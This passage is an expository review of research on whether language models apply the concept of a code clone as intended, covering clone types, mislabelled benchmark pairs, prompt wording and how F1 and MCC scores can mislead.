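# Whether language models grasp the concept a task names, and what a definition in the prompt changes

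## Code clones, and the difference between a name, a concept and a definition

People ask large language models in ordinary words whether a news report describes a protest, whether a comment is toxic or whether two programs are clones, and they assume that the model will apply the concept they have in mind. That assumption is hard to test because such words seldom determine which cases they cover, and the people asking often disagree among themselves.

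In software engineering, a code clone is a pair of code fragments that are similar under some stated definition of similarity. Programmers produce clones by copying and pasting, or by unknowingly writing the same thing twice. Clones matter because a bug in one copy is usually in the other too, and because teams that build one product for several platforms have to carry each change from one programming language to the next. Researchers have sorted clones into types since the early 1990s and have collected millions of labelled pairs. Anyone can check a label by reading or running the two programs.

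Here is a short Java method, followed by a Python function:

```java
static int sumOfSquares(int[] xs) {
    int total = 0;
    for (int x : xs) {
        total += x * x;
    }
    return total;
}
```

```python
def sum_of_squares(values):
    return sum(v * v for v in values)
```

The Java method and the Python function both add up the squares of a list of whole numbers. A programmer who wants to know which parts of a product need the same change would call them clones. Someone looking for copied text would not, since the two share hardly a word. Someone who demands the same output for every input would not either, because a Java `int` cannot exceed 2,147,483,647 and wraps round to negative numbers beyond that, while Python's integers grow as needed. For a list that holds only the number 50,000, the Python function returns 2,500,000,000 and the Java method returns −1,794,967,296.

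### The four clone types

Code clones have no formal definition. Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo quote the clone researcher Ira Baxter, who in 2002 described clones as segments of code that are "similar according to some definition of similarity". Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul (2025) write in *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* that Baxter meant this as a joke, but researchers have yet to find a definition they prefer.

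Researchers do share a scheme of four clone types. *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking* (Svajlenko and Roy, 2020) sets it out roughly as follows. The examples in brackets are changes to a copy of the Java method above.

- Type-1: identical code, apart from white space, layout and comments. (Someone adds a comment.)
- Type-2: identical structure, with different names or literal values. (`total` becomes `acc`.)
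- Type-3: similar code in which someone has added, removed or changed statements. (A new line skips negative numbers.)
- Type-4: dissimilar code with the same or similar functionality. (A recursive method replaces the loop.)

Types 1 to 3 concern the text of the code, and researchers group them as syntactic clones. Type 4 concerns what the code does, so it is usually called a semantic clone.

A tool can detect Type 1 and Type 2 clones mechanically. It splits both fragments into tokens, drops comments and spacing, replaces every name with one common placeholder and every literal value with another, and compares the two sequences. Detecting Type 3 clones also requires a threshold for how much a copy can be edited before it stops being a clone, and researchers disagree on where to set it. There is no general procedure for Type 4 because, by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every pair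 of programs whether they compute the same function.

Svajlenko and Roy call Types 3 and 4 "fuzzy", and older definitions of both types do disagree. In 1993, Carter and colleagues defined a Type-3 clone as very similar code with small changes that tailor it to a new function, while in 2009 Roy and colleagues required only a copy with changed, added or removed statements. For Type 4, Carter's definition requires identical functionality, however similar the texts are, and Roy's requires the same computation in a different syntax. Two methods with identical behaviour and nearly identical text are therefore a Type-4 clone under Carter's definition but not under Roy's.

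The Java and Python pair is a cross-language clone, which by convention is Type-4. *Pathways to Leverage Transcompiler based Data Augmentation for Cross-Language Clone Detection* (2023) classifies such pairs this way, and *The Struggles of LLMs in Cross-Lingual Code Clone Detection* (Moumoula, Kaboré and colleagues, 2024) defines a cross-lingual clone as a semantic clone whose fragments are in different programming languages.

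### Hard cases

Some pairs of code don't fit neatly into the clone types. The columns of this table are four definitions of a clone that someone might reasonably adopt.

| Pair | Similar text (Types 1–3) | Same steps | Same output for every valid input | Same task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Java method and its line-by-line Python translation | No | Yes | Yes, unless number types or error handling differ | Yes |
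| Bubble sort and merge sort | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Two solutions of one problem, one with a bug | Usually no | No | No | Yes, if attempting the task is enough |
| Two near-identical methods, one with `>` where the other has `<` | Yes, Type-3 | No | No | Usually no |

Every row contains at least one yes and one no, so whether a pair counts as a clone depends on the column.

A line-by-line translation between Java and Python is a clone in the ordinary sense, but it fits none of the four types well. Types 1 to 3 assume a single language, and Java and Python have different tokens. Type-4, as Svajlenko and Roy define it, requires dissimilar syntax, but the translation keeps the structure of the original.

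Whether a bubble sort and a merge sort are clones is an open question. Bubble sort swaps neighbours until the list is in order; merge sort splits the list, sorts the halves and joins them. The results are the same, but the algorithms are different. In practice, researchers tend to call such pairs clones. In *Identifying and Characterizing Semantic Clones of Solidity Functions* (2026), a study of the main language for blockchain contracts, 16% of the validated Type-4 clones are labelled as reaching the same goal by different algorithms. *Oreo* (2018) describes a clone detector that paired an insertion sort with a bubble sort, though its developers attributed the match to chance, since the tool does not identify either method as a sort.

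People disagree about whether a buggy solution is a clone of a correct one, because they disagree about whether the programmer's intention counts. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a test of whether models can tell that two programs are equivalent, treats a correct and a wrong submission to the same contest problem as inequivalent. Moumoula and colleagues used only validated solutions, so the case doesn't arise in their data. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul came across it by accident. Both had judged two palindrome checkers to be functionally similar, but they withdrew the label after an explanation written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, drew their attention to a logical error in the pair that they had overlooked. A reader who thinks that a broken palindrome checker is still a palindrome checker would have kept the label.

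It is easy to make near-identical texts that compute different things. Oza, Govil and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*, built a benchmark from seven kinds of small edit, each in a harmless and a harmful version. For example, the harmless edit reverses the condition of an if-statement and swaps its two branches, which preserves the behaviour. The harmful one reverses the condition without swapping the branches. A detector that compares text classifies both results as clones of the original because both edits are small.

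### Name, concept, definition and benchmark answer

Discussions of whether a model "understands clones" tend to run four things together.

The task name is the word a prompt uses for the concept to be applied, here "clone". The concept is the rule someone actually uses to accept some pairs of code and reject others. The person asking has a concept, and the model has one too, or at least behaves as if it did. The model's prior concept is what it takes the task name to mean when the prompt contains no definition. A supplied definition is a statement in the prompt of what the task name should mean for this task. The benchmark answer is the answer a dataset counts as correct, which its makers decide by their own labelling rule.

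Any two of these can disagree, and the trouble is not peculiar to code (researchers who count protests have rival definitions of "protest"). A single word can even change its meaning inside one dataset. Li and colleagues use "equivalent" for four kinds of program and put a different definition in the prompt for each:

- C programs, some of which have lost code that a compiler judged useless, must have identical internal states at every corresponding point.
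- Programs for graphics processors must give the same mathematical output, rounding errors aside.
- Assembly programs must leave the same values in certain named registers, and anything else they change does not matter.
- Contest solutions must give the same output for every valid input, as the problem description defines "valid".

A programmer could fairly call two C programs equivalent because they print the same result, and be wrong by the first of these rules.

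A benchmark's labels can also differ from its stated definition. The best-documented case is BigCloneBench, a collection of about 8.9 million Java clone pairs. Its makers define a Type-4 clone as dissimilar code that implements the same functionality. But they chose 43 common jobs, such as "Copy File", and asked judges whether individual methods contained the job, not whether two methods did the same thing. They then counted any two methods with the same mark as a clone pair, even if the methods also did other things, "related or unrelated". For example, one method that uploads a file to a server is marked as both "Copy File" and "Connect to FTP Server", so it forms a clone pair with every method in the set that only copies a file.

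Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul examined a random sample of 406 pairs from the part of the dataset with the least textual overlap, which holds 95% of the dataset's clone pairs. They judged whether the two methods in each pair had the same main purpose, and estimated that 93.9% of the pairs in that part did not. If every pair they first disagreed on is counted as a clone, the estimate falls to 84.4%. They acknowledge that the figure depends on their criterion, but some labels are wrong on any criterion. For example, of two methods marked as transposing a matrix, one computes distances between points and the other generates a random graph.

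Zhu, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Based Code Clone Detection*, tested five models on Java pairs from BigCloneBench and CodeNet. CodeNet is a collection of contest submissions, and two accepted solutions to the same problem count as clones. Among the pairs with the least similar text, o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, found up to 90% of the CodeNet clones but under 1% of the BigCloneBench ones. Zhu and colleagues concluded that accuracy on contest code does not carry over to open-source software. Given what Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul found, much of the gap more likely arose because o3-mini correctly rejected BigCloneBench pairs that were mislabelled as clones.

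CodeNet's rule has a smaller, subtler weakness. Suppose a contest problem guarantees one line of input, and one accepted solution also handles several lines while another does not. Because both were accepted, the benchmark labels them clones. A model that sees only the code has no information about the guarantee, and it may correctly answer that the programs behave differently. Zhu and colleagues point out that their evaluation would count this answer as an error.

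### Three ways to get a wrong answer

Even without faulty labels, a model can go wrong in three ways when someone asks whether two programs are clones, meaning that they do the same job. It may take "clone" to mean something else, have the right concept but misjudge the two programs, or fail to use the definition it was given.

With the sum-of-squares pair, a model that takes "clone" to mean copied text will answer no, and a one-sentence definition might be enough to correct it. A model that correctly tries to compare what the two pieces of code do may also answer no because it misreads the compact Python line. A definition does little for that model, which needs to be better at reading code. Another model may be given the definition, perhaps even repeat it in its explanation, and still judge the pair by how the text looks.

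All three produce the same "no", so they can't be told apart by score. Oza and colleagues' work shows how hard the diagnosis can be. They asked models whether two programs were semantically equivalent, meaning that they give the same output for any input. Some pairs were identical copies until one copy was given a harmful edit. GPT-4o recognised that these were no longer equivalent 81% of the time, and GPT-5.1, from November 2025, did so 93% of the time. The misses look like plain misjudgement. The researchers also read the models' written reasoning on a related group of pairs, which were two different solutions with a planted error. In many correct answers, the model said "not equivalent" because the algorithms differed and never mentioned the error.

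GPT-5.1 did worse on a task that seems easier. Given two correct, unedited solutions to the same problem, written differently, it called only 50% to 57% of the pairs equivalent. It may again have misjudged the code, but some of its "not equivalent" answers may be right on a strict reading. The prompts leave out the problem description, so the model cannot know which inputs are allowed, and two accepted solutions may well differ on inputs that the problem rules out. The accuracy figures don't show how many of the "not equivalent" answers are right for this reason.

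Definitions also leave gaps, so it can be hard to tell whether a model has ignored a definition or interpreted it. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul defined functional similarity in writing, then disagreed with each other on 22 of the 37 sampled pairs that compute a secure hash, a short fingerprint of some data. With their general definition in its prompt, GPT-4o rejected seven hash pairs that they had finally accepted, because of differences such as the hash algorithm or the encoding. The two researchers kept their own labels, but acknowledged that a task requiring the same algorithm or output format could count fewer pairs as similar.

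### Ways of putting the question

A name-only prompt names the task without explaining it. In *Towards Understanding the Capability of Large Language Models on Code Clone Detection*, Dou, Shan and colleagues (2023) used one as their baseline, which asked the model to analyse two snippets, "determine if they are code clones", and answer yes or no. The result depends on both the model's prior concept of a code clone and its skill at reading code, in unknown proportions.

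A prompt can also describe the relation between two programs without using the word "clone". Zhu and colleagues tested three prompts that ask about clones and one that asks whether two programs "solve identical problems with the same inputs and outputs" on 1,400 Java pairs. The description replaces the task name rather than defining it, but it serves the same purpose as a definition. They reported F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding clones and avoiding false alarms. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, scored 0.83 with the description and at best 0.38 with the word. Mistral 7B, a small open model, scored 0.47 with the description and 0.93 with the word. "Clone" therefore seems to be a narrow term for GPT-4o-mini, which found fewer than a quarter of the clones when the prompt used it, and a broad one for Mistral.

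A definition that suits Type-4 clones can also lead models to miss Type-2 clones, whose code is identical once names are ignored. With the description in the prompt, no model recognised every Type-2 pair. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the models rejected pairs whose functions had different names because the prompt asked about what the code does, not its text.

A demonstration is an example with its answer, placed in the prompt before the case to be judged. Giving a model demonstrations is also called few-shot prompting. Demonstrations only imply a definition, and only for the kinds of cases they cover. For example, the sum-of-squares pair with the answer "yes" would indicate that the programming language does not matter, but not whether a bug does.

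Chain-of-thought prompts ask the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Dou and colleagues tried several, which asked the model to give a similarity score first, to list the most similar lines first, or to explain what each snippet does in isolation and then compare the explanations. Such steps can suggest a particular concept of a clone as well as prompt more reasoning. Asking for similar lines steers the model towards textual similarity, and asking what each snippet does steers it towards functional similarity, so better performance after one of these prompts need not come from better reasoning.

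The gains are uneven. When Oza and colleagues asked models to reason before answering, accuracy on edited pairs rose from 57% to 62% for Mistral 7B but fell from 86% to 78% for GPT-4o. Li and colleagues tested 17 models and found that demonstrations and step-by-step prompts barely helped. The best model, o3-mini, reached 78% on a test where guessing gives 50%.

### What the scores measure

Most results on clone detection come as F1 scores, which are easy to misread. Take an invented test of 100 pairs, 50 of them clones. Precision is the share of a model's "clone" answers that are right. Recall is the share of the real clones that it finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

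F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a test set has 100 pairs of code fragments, 50 of which are clones. A cautious model answers "clone" for 10 pairs and is right each time. Its precision is 10/10 = 1.00, its recall is 10/50 = 0.20, and its F1 is 0.40/1.20 = 0.33. Another model answers "clone" for every pair, regardless of the code. Its precision is 50/100 = 0.50, its recall is 50/50 = 1.00, and its F1 is 1.00/1.50 = 0.67. This is twice the cautious model's F1, even though the second model's answers don't distinguish clones from other pairs.

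Models differ widely in how readily they call a pair of programs a clone. On pairs in different languages, Moumoula and colleagues measured a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.21 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, against 0.51 and 0.98 for LLaMA2-Chat-7B. A new prompt can therefore double a cautious model's F1 just by making it answer "clone" more often, without improving its ability to tell clones from other pairs.

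Three other measures give some protection against this.

- Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 for "clone" and the F1 for "not a clone": 0.52 for the cautious model and 0.33 for the one that always says "clone".
- Weighted F1 averages the same two numbers in proportion to how many cases each class has, so on this evenly split test it equals macro-F1.
- The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for answers unrelated to the truth: 0.33 for the cautious model and, by convention, 0 for the other.

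With TP and TN for the correct "clone" and "not a clone" answers, and FP and FN for the wrong ones, the formula for the last is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The choice of measure matters most when one class is much larger than the other. The public release of BigCloneBench has 8,584,153 pairs labelled as clones and 279,032 labelled as non-clones. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul calculated that a program that always answers "clone" would score an F1 of 0.984 and an MCC of 0 on it.

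## Whether models recognise clones across programming languages

Moumoula and colleagues tested whether language models recognise clones across programming languages, and concluded that the models are "not fully aware of the notion of code clones" in that setting. Their main evidence is that most of the models did badly when the prompt asked about "clones" and better when it described the relation the researchers had in mind. The improvement is real, but unfamiliarity with the notion doesn't explain several of their other results.

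The five models date from 2023 and 2024, and all are weak by the standards of late 2026. GPT-3.5-Turbo is an OpenAI model that powered early versions of ChatGPT. The others are the open models LLaMA2-Chat-7B, Falcon-7B-Instruct, StarChat-β and StarCoder2-15B-Instruct, the last two of which specialise in code.

### Where the pairs came from

The researchers took 3,000 clone pairs and 3,000 non-clone pairs from each of two collections of programs, XLCoST and CodeNet. XLCoST holds solutions to mostly simple exercises from GeeksforGeeks, a site that teaches programming. CodeNet holds solutions to harder contest problems, such as finding the smallest number of swaps that turns a string into a palindrome. In every pair, one program is in Java and the other is in one of four languages for XLCoST or one of ten for CodeNet, from C and Python to OCaml and Rust.

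The researchers labelled each pair by the problems its programs solve, without comparing the programs themselves. Two accepted solutions to the same problem count as clones, and solutions to two different problems count as non-clones. To choose the different problems, the researchers computed an embedding, a list of numbers that a model produces so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, for each problem description. They grouped similar problems, took the most complicated problem in each group and looked for the problem whose embedding was furthest from it.

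This makes the non-clones easy to reject. If one program counts swaps in a string and the other finds a route through a maze, a model needs only a rough idea of what each does to tell them apart. The test never pairs a correct program with a buggy attempt at the same problem, and few if any of its pairs solve closely related problems. Moumoula and colleagues acknowledge that their method may leave out such "close misses". The clones, however, are hard to recognise because the researchers picked the most complex code they could find. A test with hard clones and easy non-clones favours any prompt that makes a model more likely to answer "clone", because the model finds more clones while raising few false alarms.

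### The simple prompt and the improved one

With the name-only prompt, which the researchers call the simple prompt, the model must "determine whether they are clones, regardless of the programming language". Six more prompts, inspired by the chain-of-thought prompts of Dou and colleagues, require some kind of analysis. One of these requires only a similarity score from 0 to 10 and does not mention clones.

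The eighth prompt, the "improved" one, doesn't mention clones either. It begins "Consider the overall structure and logic of the following two codes", and the model must then "determine if the two code snippets perform a similar task". This works more like a different question than a definition of clones, though Moumoula and colleagues present it as a definition that avoids the word. The question is very close to the labelling rule, under which two programs are clones if they solve the same problem. A good score therefore shows that a model can apply the rule when the prompt more or less states it.

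The researchers wrote the improved prompt after reading the models' answers to the other prompts. Explanations of correct answers usually mentioned the programs' overall structure and logic, so the researchers put that phrase in the new prompt and tested it on the same pairs. Fresh pairs would have been a better test, but a single sentence is unlikely to overfit thousands of pairs. The match between the prompt and the labels is a bigger concern.

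The table shows how the change affected results on CodeNet. Each cell gives the result for the simple prompt, then the improved prompt. Accuracy is the share of pairs that the model judged correctly. Exactly half the pairs are clones, so accuracy can be calculated from the two columns before it, and a model that guesses scores 0.50.

| Model | Clones found | Non-clones called clones | Accuracy | F1 for clones |
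|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.21 → 0.66 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.61 → 0.83 | 0.34 → 0.79 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-7B | 0.98 → 0.40 | 0.96 → 0.22 | 0.51 → 0.59 | 0.67 → 0.50 |
| StarChat-β | 0.22 → 0.34 | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.49 → 0.55 | 0.30 → 0.43 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 0.02 → 0.17 | 0.00 → 0.08 | 0.51 → 0.55 | 0.03 → 0.27 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.89 → 0.86 | 0.89 → 0.85 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.64 → 0.63 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo found three times as many clones with the improved prompt as with the simple one, still with almost no false positives. LLaMA2 also got somewhat better at telling clones from non-clones, but its F1 for clones fell because with the simple prompt it had labelled nearly every pair a clone, which F1 rewards.

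The other three models performed close to chance with either prompt, so their results are weak evidence of how they understood the word "clone". They may have had the wrong concept, or been unable to follow contest code whatever the question. StarCoder2 also sometimes answered that programs in different languages can't be clones, although most of the prompts told it to disregard the language.

The best evidence for the researchers' conclusion is LLaMA2's performance on XLCoST. With the simple prompt, the model labelled all of the clones and 99% of the non-clones as clones. With the improved prompt, it correctly identified 89% of the clones and 75% of the non-clones, so its accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.82. LLaMA2 could evidently compare simple programs in different languages, but the simple prompt did not get it to do so.

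### A missing notion or a strict one

GPT-3.5-Turbo, by contrast, had an F1 of 0.98 for clones on XLCoST with the simple prompt, and the improved prompt did not raise it. To score that high, the model must already have had some notion of a cross-language clone. The XLCoST programs are easier, and Moumoula and colleagues suspect that some were in the model's training data, but familiarity with the programs would not by itself teach a model what the word "clone" covers.

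On CodeNet, GPT-3.5-Turbo also improved with prompts that define nothing:

| Prompt | Clones found | F1 for clones |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Explain each program, then compare the explanations | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Give a similarity score and reasoning, then answer | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| List the most similar lines, then answer | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Reason in detail, then answer | 0.59 | 0.74 |
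| Analyse in one step, answer in another | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Improved | 0.66 | 0.79 |

Precision was at least 0.98 in every row. All the prompts except the last ask whether the programs are clones without explaining the term, yet two of them did almost as well as the improved prompt. When the researchers counted a similarity score of 5 or more as "clone", GPT-3.5-Turbo reached a macro-F1 of 0.78 on CodeNet, compared with 0.53 for the simple prompt and 0.82 for the improved one. So the model could mostly tell which pairs were alike, but often did not label them clones.

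GPT-3.5-Turbo seems to have started with a strict concept of a clone rather than none. It accepted some pairs with little text in common, so it didn't limit clones to copied text, but it didn't treat a shared task as enough. Extra reasoning and a different question both made it less strict. The test can't show how lenient a model should be, because its non-clones are so easy to reject that even an overly lenient model could do it.

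The results for each language are the researchers' main evidence that the model attended to surface form. The scores are again macro-F1, on which a model that always answers "no" gets 0.33. With the simple prompt, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored from 0.46 on Java–Go pairs to 0.68 on Java–C pairs. With the improved prompt, the range narrowed to 0.78 (PHP) to 0.86 (C# and Rust), and Java–Rust pairs gained most, rising from 0.47. Moumoula and colleagues infer that similar syntax helps when the prompt doesn't explain what a clone is, but only C clearly fits this explanation. C# is at least as similar to Java, yet it scored 0.54 with the simple prompt, about the same as JavaScript and Python.

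### Describing two programs correctly and still saying no

*Investigating the Efficacy of Large Language Models for Code Clone Detection* (Khajezade, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported the first experiment to separate understanding the code from applying the word "clone". The researchers gave ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5-Turbo, two CodeNet programs that compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers. It correctly identified what both programs do but failed to call them clones. When the researchers asked instead whether the programs solve identical problems, a wording Zhu and colleagues later borrowed, it said yes.

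Misreading can't explain that answer, though it is a single example that the researchers picked to make a point. The second row of the table above shows something similar on a larger scale. GPT-3.5-Turbo first explained each program, then judged from its own explanations whether the two were clones, and still found only 27% of the clones. Some of the explanations may have been wrong or too vague to match.

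Khajezade and colleagues then compared the two questions on 1,000 pairs of Java programs and 1,000 pairs with one Java and one Ruby program. Half the pairs in each set were clones. For the Java–Java pairs, the new question raised recall from 0.35 to nearly 1.00 but lowered precision from 1.00 to 0.78. For the Java–Ruby pairs, it raised recall from 0.75 to 0.98 and lowered precision from 0.95 to 0.80.

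F1 improved in both cases, but accuracy rose much more on Java–Java pairs. Calculated from the published figures, ChatGPT's accuracy went from about 67% to 86% on Java–Java pairs and from about 85% to 86% on Java–Ruby pairs. The new question made the model more lenient across languages, so it found more clones but also wrongly accepted about a quarter of the non-clones, up from 4%. The non-clones came from randomly chosen other problems, not from the most distant ones, which may be why leniency added errors in this test but not in the test by Moumoula and colleagues.

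With the name-only question, ChatGPT found more than twice as many clones between Java and Ruby as within Java. The opposite should have happened if it had taken "clone" to mean similar text. Moumoula and colleagues used the same model, the same source of programs and a similar question, but their macro-F1 for Java–Ruby pairs was 0.49, while the 2024 study's results imply about 0.85. The most obvious difference is that Moumoula and colleagues selected the most complex programs. The difficulty of the code seems to matter about as much as the wording of the question.

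### Sorting the mistakes by cause

Chen, Jiang and Ahmed (2025), in *From Bias To Improved Prompts*, tried to classify the mistakes models make about clones. They tested PaLM, a Google model from 2022, on Java–Python pairs from AVATAR, a dataset of translated programs, and on Python pairs from the PoolC dataset. Their prompt named clones without defining them. When PaLM answered wrongly, they told it the answer was wrong and asked for the reason. Two of the researchers read 100 of these explanations and settled on eight categories of mistake.

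In one category, PaLM misunderstands the definition and takes "clone" to mean identical code. In another, it misreads the code. In the remaining six, it rejects a pair over a difference that the researchers consider irrelevant, such as variable names, the order of operations, the choice of data structure or the names of library functions. One of these six is debatable, because someone who defines clones by their outputs could agree with PaLM's answer. The researchers count a program that searches a deck for a card and one that searches a list for a number as clones if both use binary search, and say that the theme distracts the model.

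Most of the categories therefore concern the concept. But a model's explanation of a mistake, given after it is told it was wrong, is weak evidence of what caused the mistake. The reported frequencies, which average 38% for the misconception and 35% for misreading, are even weaker evidence because they overlap and come from software that groups explanations by topic. For AVATAR, the software found only three topics to match with eight categories.

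As a remedy, the researchers added eight one-sentence "lessons" to the prompt. The first explains that clones have similar functionality, so "the code does not necessarily need to be identical". With all eight lessons, PaLM's recall on Java–Python pairs with comments rose from 77% to 98%, while precision fell from 98% to 96%. The longer prompt corrected 175 answers and made 20 correct answers wrong. Accuracy rose from 88% to 97%, a clear gain, unlike the Java–Ruby result. The researchers say they drew the error categories mainly from the Python pairs, so the Java–Python pairs were a nearly fresh test of the lessons.

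Some lessons made PaLM's results worse when added one at a time. One was that variations in approach should not decide whether code is cloned. A model that followed it would accept more clones, but PaLM's recall on Python pairs without comments dropped from 74% to 58%, and F1 fell on all four versions of the data. A lesson about the order of operations had a similar effect. PaLM was plainly not applying each lesson as a rule. The most useful single lesson was a general one, that logic matters more than minor differences in the code.

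### Classifiers that learn from labelled pairs

The best result in the study by Moumoula and colleagues came from classifying embeddings rather than prompting a language model. They computed an embedding of each program with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which handles both code and ordinary text. For each pair of programs, they took the difference between the two embeddings and trained a support vector machine, a standard classification method, to use it to tell clones from non-clones. On CodeNet this method had a macro-F1 of 0.99, against 0.82 for GPT-3.5-Turbo with the improved prompt. GraphCodeBERT and UniXcoder, two older and much smaller code models, reached 0.97 and 0.92 after training on labelled pairs, though only on programs short enough to fit their input limits.

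Much of the performance came from training. Without it, the researchers called a pair a clone if its embeddings were similar enough. This method had an F1 of 0.98 on XLCoST but 0.74 or 0.78 on CodeNet (the paper gives both figures), no better than the language model's own similarity scores.

The comparison is hardly fair, because the trained classifiers learned the labelling rule from thousands of examples, while GPT-3.5-Turbo was given one sentence. The choice of non-clones also favoured the classifiers. Moumoula and colleagues picked pairs whose problem descriptions had embeddings that were far apart, so the embeddings of the solutions were likely to be far apart too. A classifier can separate such pairs very well without having any concept that would carry over to other pairs.

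Results from another test suggest that this limitation is real. Khajezade and colleagues also trained GraphCodeBERT on CodeNet, but it labelled almost all of their Java–Ruby pairs as clones and scored an F1 of 0.67. ChatGPT scored 0.88 with no training for the task. The most likely explanation is that the training and test pairs were less alike in that study.

Khajezade, Fard and Shehata (2026), in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, used a large language model's answers to train small models. They had DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, compare CodeNet programs in different languages by functionality, mathematical logic and structure, and end with a "conclusion on clone status". They discarded the answers that disagreed with the benchmark and trained two small open models on the remaining 10,671. Scaled F1 rose by 7 to 9 points for Phi-3 and by 23 to 27 points for Qwen2.5-Coder.

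The researchers kept only the answers that matched the labels, so the small models learned the benchmark's criteria for a clone along with the reasoning. They also learned to finish their answers. On Rust–Ruby pairs, the share of Qwen2.5-Coder's answers that gave a usable verdict rose from 24% before training to 68% afterwards.

### Why BigCloneBench settles little

BigCloneBench contains only Java, so it can't test recognition across languages, but papers often cite it as evidence of how well models recognise semantic clones. Zhu and colleagues matched 1,400 of its pairs to 1,400 CodeNet pairs with the same spread of textual similarity. Every model did worse on the BigCloneBench pairs, where F1 averaged over four prompts was lower by 0.52 for o3-mini, 0.42 for GPT-4o, 0.26 for GPT-4o-mini and Mistral, and 0.10 for Llama 3.1.

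The model that did best on CodeNet, o3-mini, lost the most on BigCloneBench. Its F1 was 0.72 lower there when the prompt asked whether the programs solve identical problems, and 0.40 to 0.49 lower when the prompt used the word "clone". A careful model that is asked clearly about function should do badly on BigCloneBench, because so many of its labels are wrong. Chen and colleagues left the dataset out of their study, partly because they doubted its labels.

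Faulty labels also change the meaning of a result in Zhang and Saber's *Assessing the Code Clone Detection Capability of Large Language Models* (2024). They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a definition of code clones and one demonstration, because a name-only prompt had produced inconsistent answers. Of 300 pairs labelled as clones in BigCloneBench, chosen from those with the least similar text, GPT-4 accepted 23% and GPT-3.5 accepted 7%. Zhang and Saber concluded that the models are weak at detecting semantic clones. But if Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul are right, only about 6% to 16% of such pairs are clones in the sense of sharing a main purpose, so GPT-4 may have accepted too many. The test also included no non-clones, so a model that always said "yes" would have scored 100%.

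### Newer models and harder non-clones

The wording of the question affects stronger models less. On the CodeNet pairs of Zhu and colleagues, the question about identical problems, which more than doubled GPT-4o-mini's best F1, raised GPT-4o's F1 only from 0.81 to 0.90 and o3-mini's from 0.93 to 0.94. These pairs are in Java, and the non-clones again solve different problems.

In a master's thesis from Osaka University, *Impact of Identifier Names and Syntactic Similarity on LLM-Based Type-4 Clone Detection*, Inoue (2026) tested models on 2,194 pairs of Java methods with a name-only prompt. The labels are better than most, because the dataset's makers ran the methods on each other's tests and had experts review them. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, found 88% of the clones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from the same year, found 96%. Both had an F1 of about 0.85, not far above the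 0.76 that always answering "clone" would score, since 61% of the pairs are clones.

These models are no longer too strict. The published precision and recall suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled about half of the non-clones as clones, and GPT-4.1 about a quarter. Some of these answers are defensible. Roughly half of the non-clones have a syntax similarity of at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and many of them could pass as Type-3 clones, which need only similar text. The benchmark counts methods as clones only if they have the same function, but the prompt didn't tell the models that.

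In *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026) built the kind of evaluation that earlier work lacked, using contest problems with solutions in C++, Java and Python. Two solutions to the same problem count as equivalent if both pass all the tests, and as non-equivalent if one passes and the other fails. A model therefore can't reject a pair because the topics differ. The prompt contains the problem description, a question about functional equivalence and an instruction to consider what the programs do, not how similar they look.

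The best of the nine models tested in full was o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. When the two programs were in different languages, it recognised 81% to 85% of the equivalent pairs and 87% to 93% of the non-equivalent ones. The ranges for programs in the same language were 80% to 84% and 83% to 93%, so crossing languages did not noticeably reduce its accuracy. On pairs in different languages, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B answered "equivalent" at least 97% of the time, whether or not the programs were equivalent. On easier non-clones, such a tendency can be mistaken for a broad concept of a clone.

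o4-mini did much worse on harder problems. For pairs in the same language, it recognised 83% of equivalent programs on the easiest problems and 54% on the hardest, and the share of non-equivalent programs that it wrongly accepted rose from under 6% to 33%. The question stayed the same throughout, so the model was misjudging harder code, and a faulty concept can't account for the decline. When asked three times about each of 900 pairs, it also gave inconsistent answers to 18% of them.

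Sun and colleagues examined 81 pairs that o4-mini kept getting wrong. They gave it a new prompt that defines equivalent programs as ones that "produce the same output for every possible input" and asks for step-by-step reasoning, but this corrected only nine. Some of the others may not be errors, because a program that fails for any reason, including running out of time, counts as non-equivalent. A slow program that would eventually print the right answers could still be equivalent by the prompt's definition.

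The researchers also gave the 81 pairs to two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash from Google. Both got 19 pairs right that o4-mini had missed, and all three models failed on 24. These results are a poor measure of the newer models' general accuracy, because the pairs were chosen for being hard for o4-mini. No published study appears to have given a leading 2026 model a full test on clones across programming languages.

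## Stating a definition compared with applying it

When GPT-3.5-Turbo described two programs correctly and still failed to call them clones, it may have had the wrong definition of a clone. To rule out that kind of explanation, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested models on concepts that the models could define, such as the haiku and the sunk cost fallacy. The models almost always defined the concepts correctly but often misapplied them.

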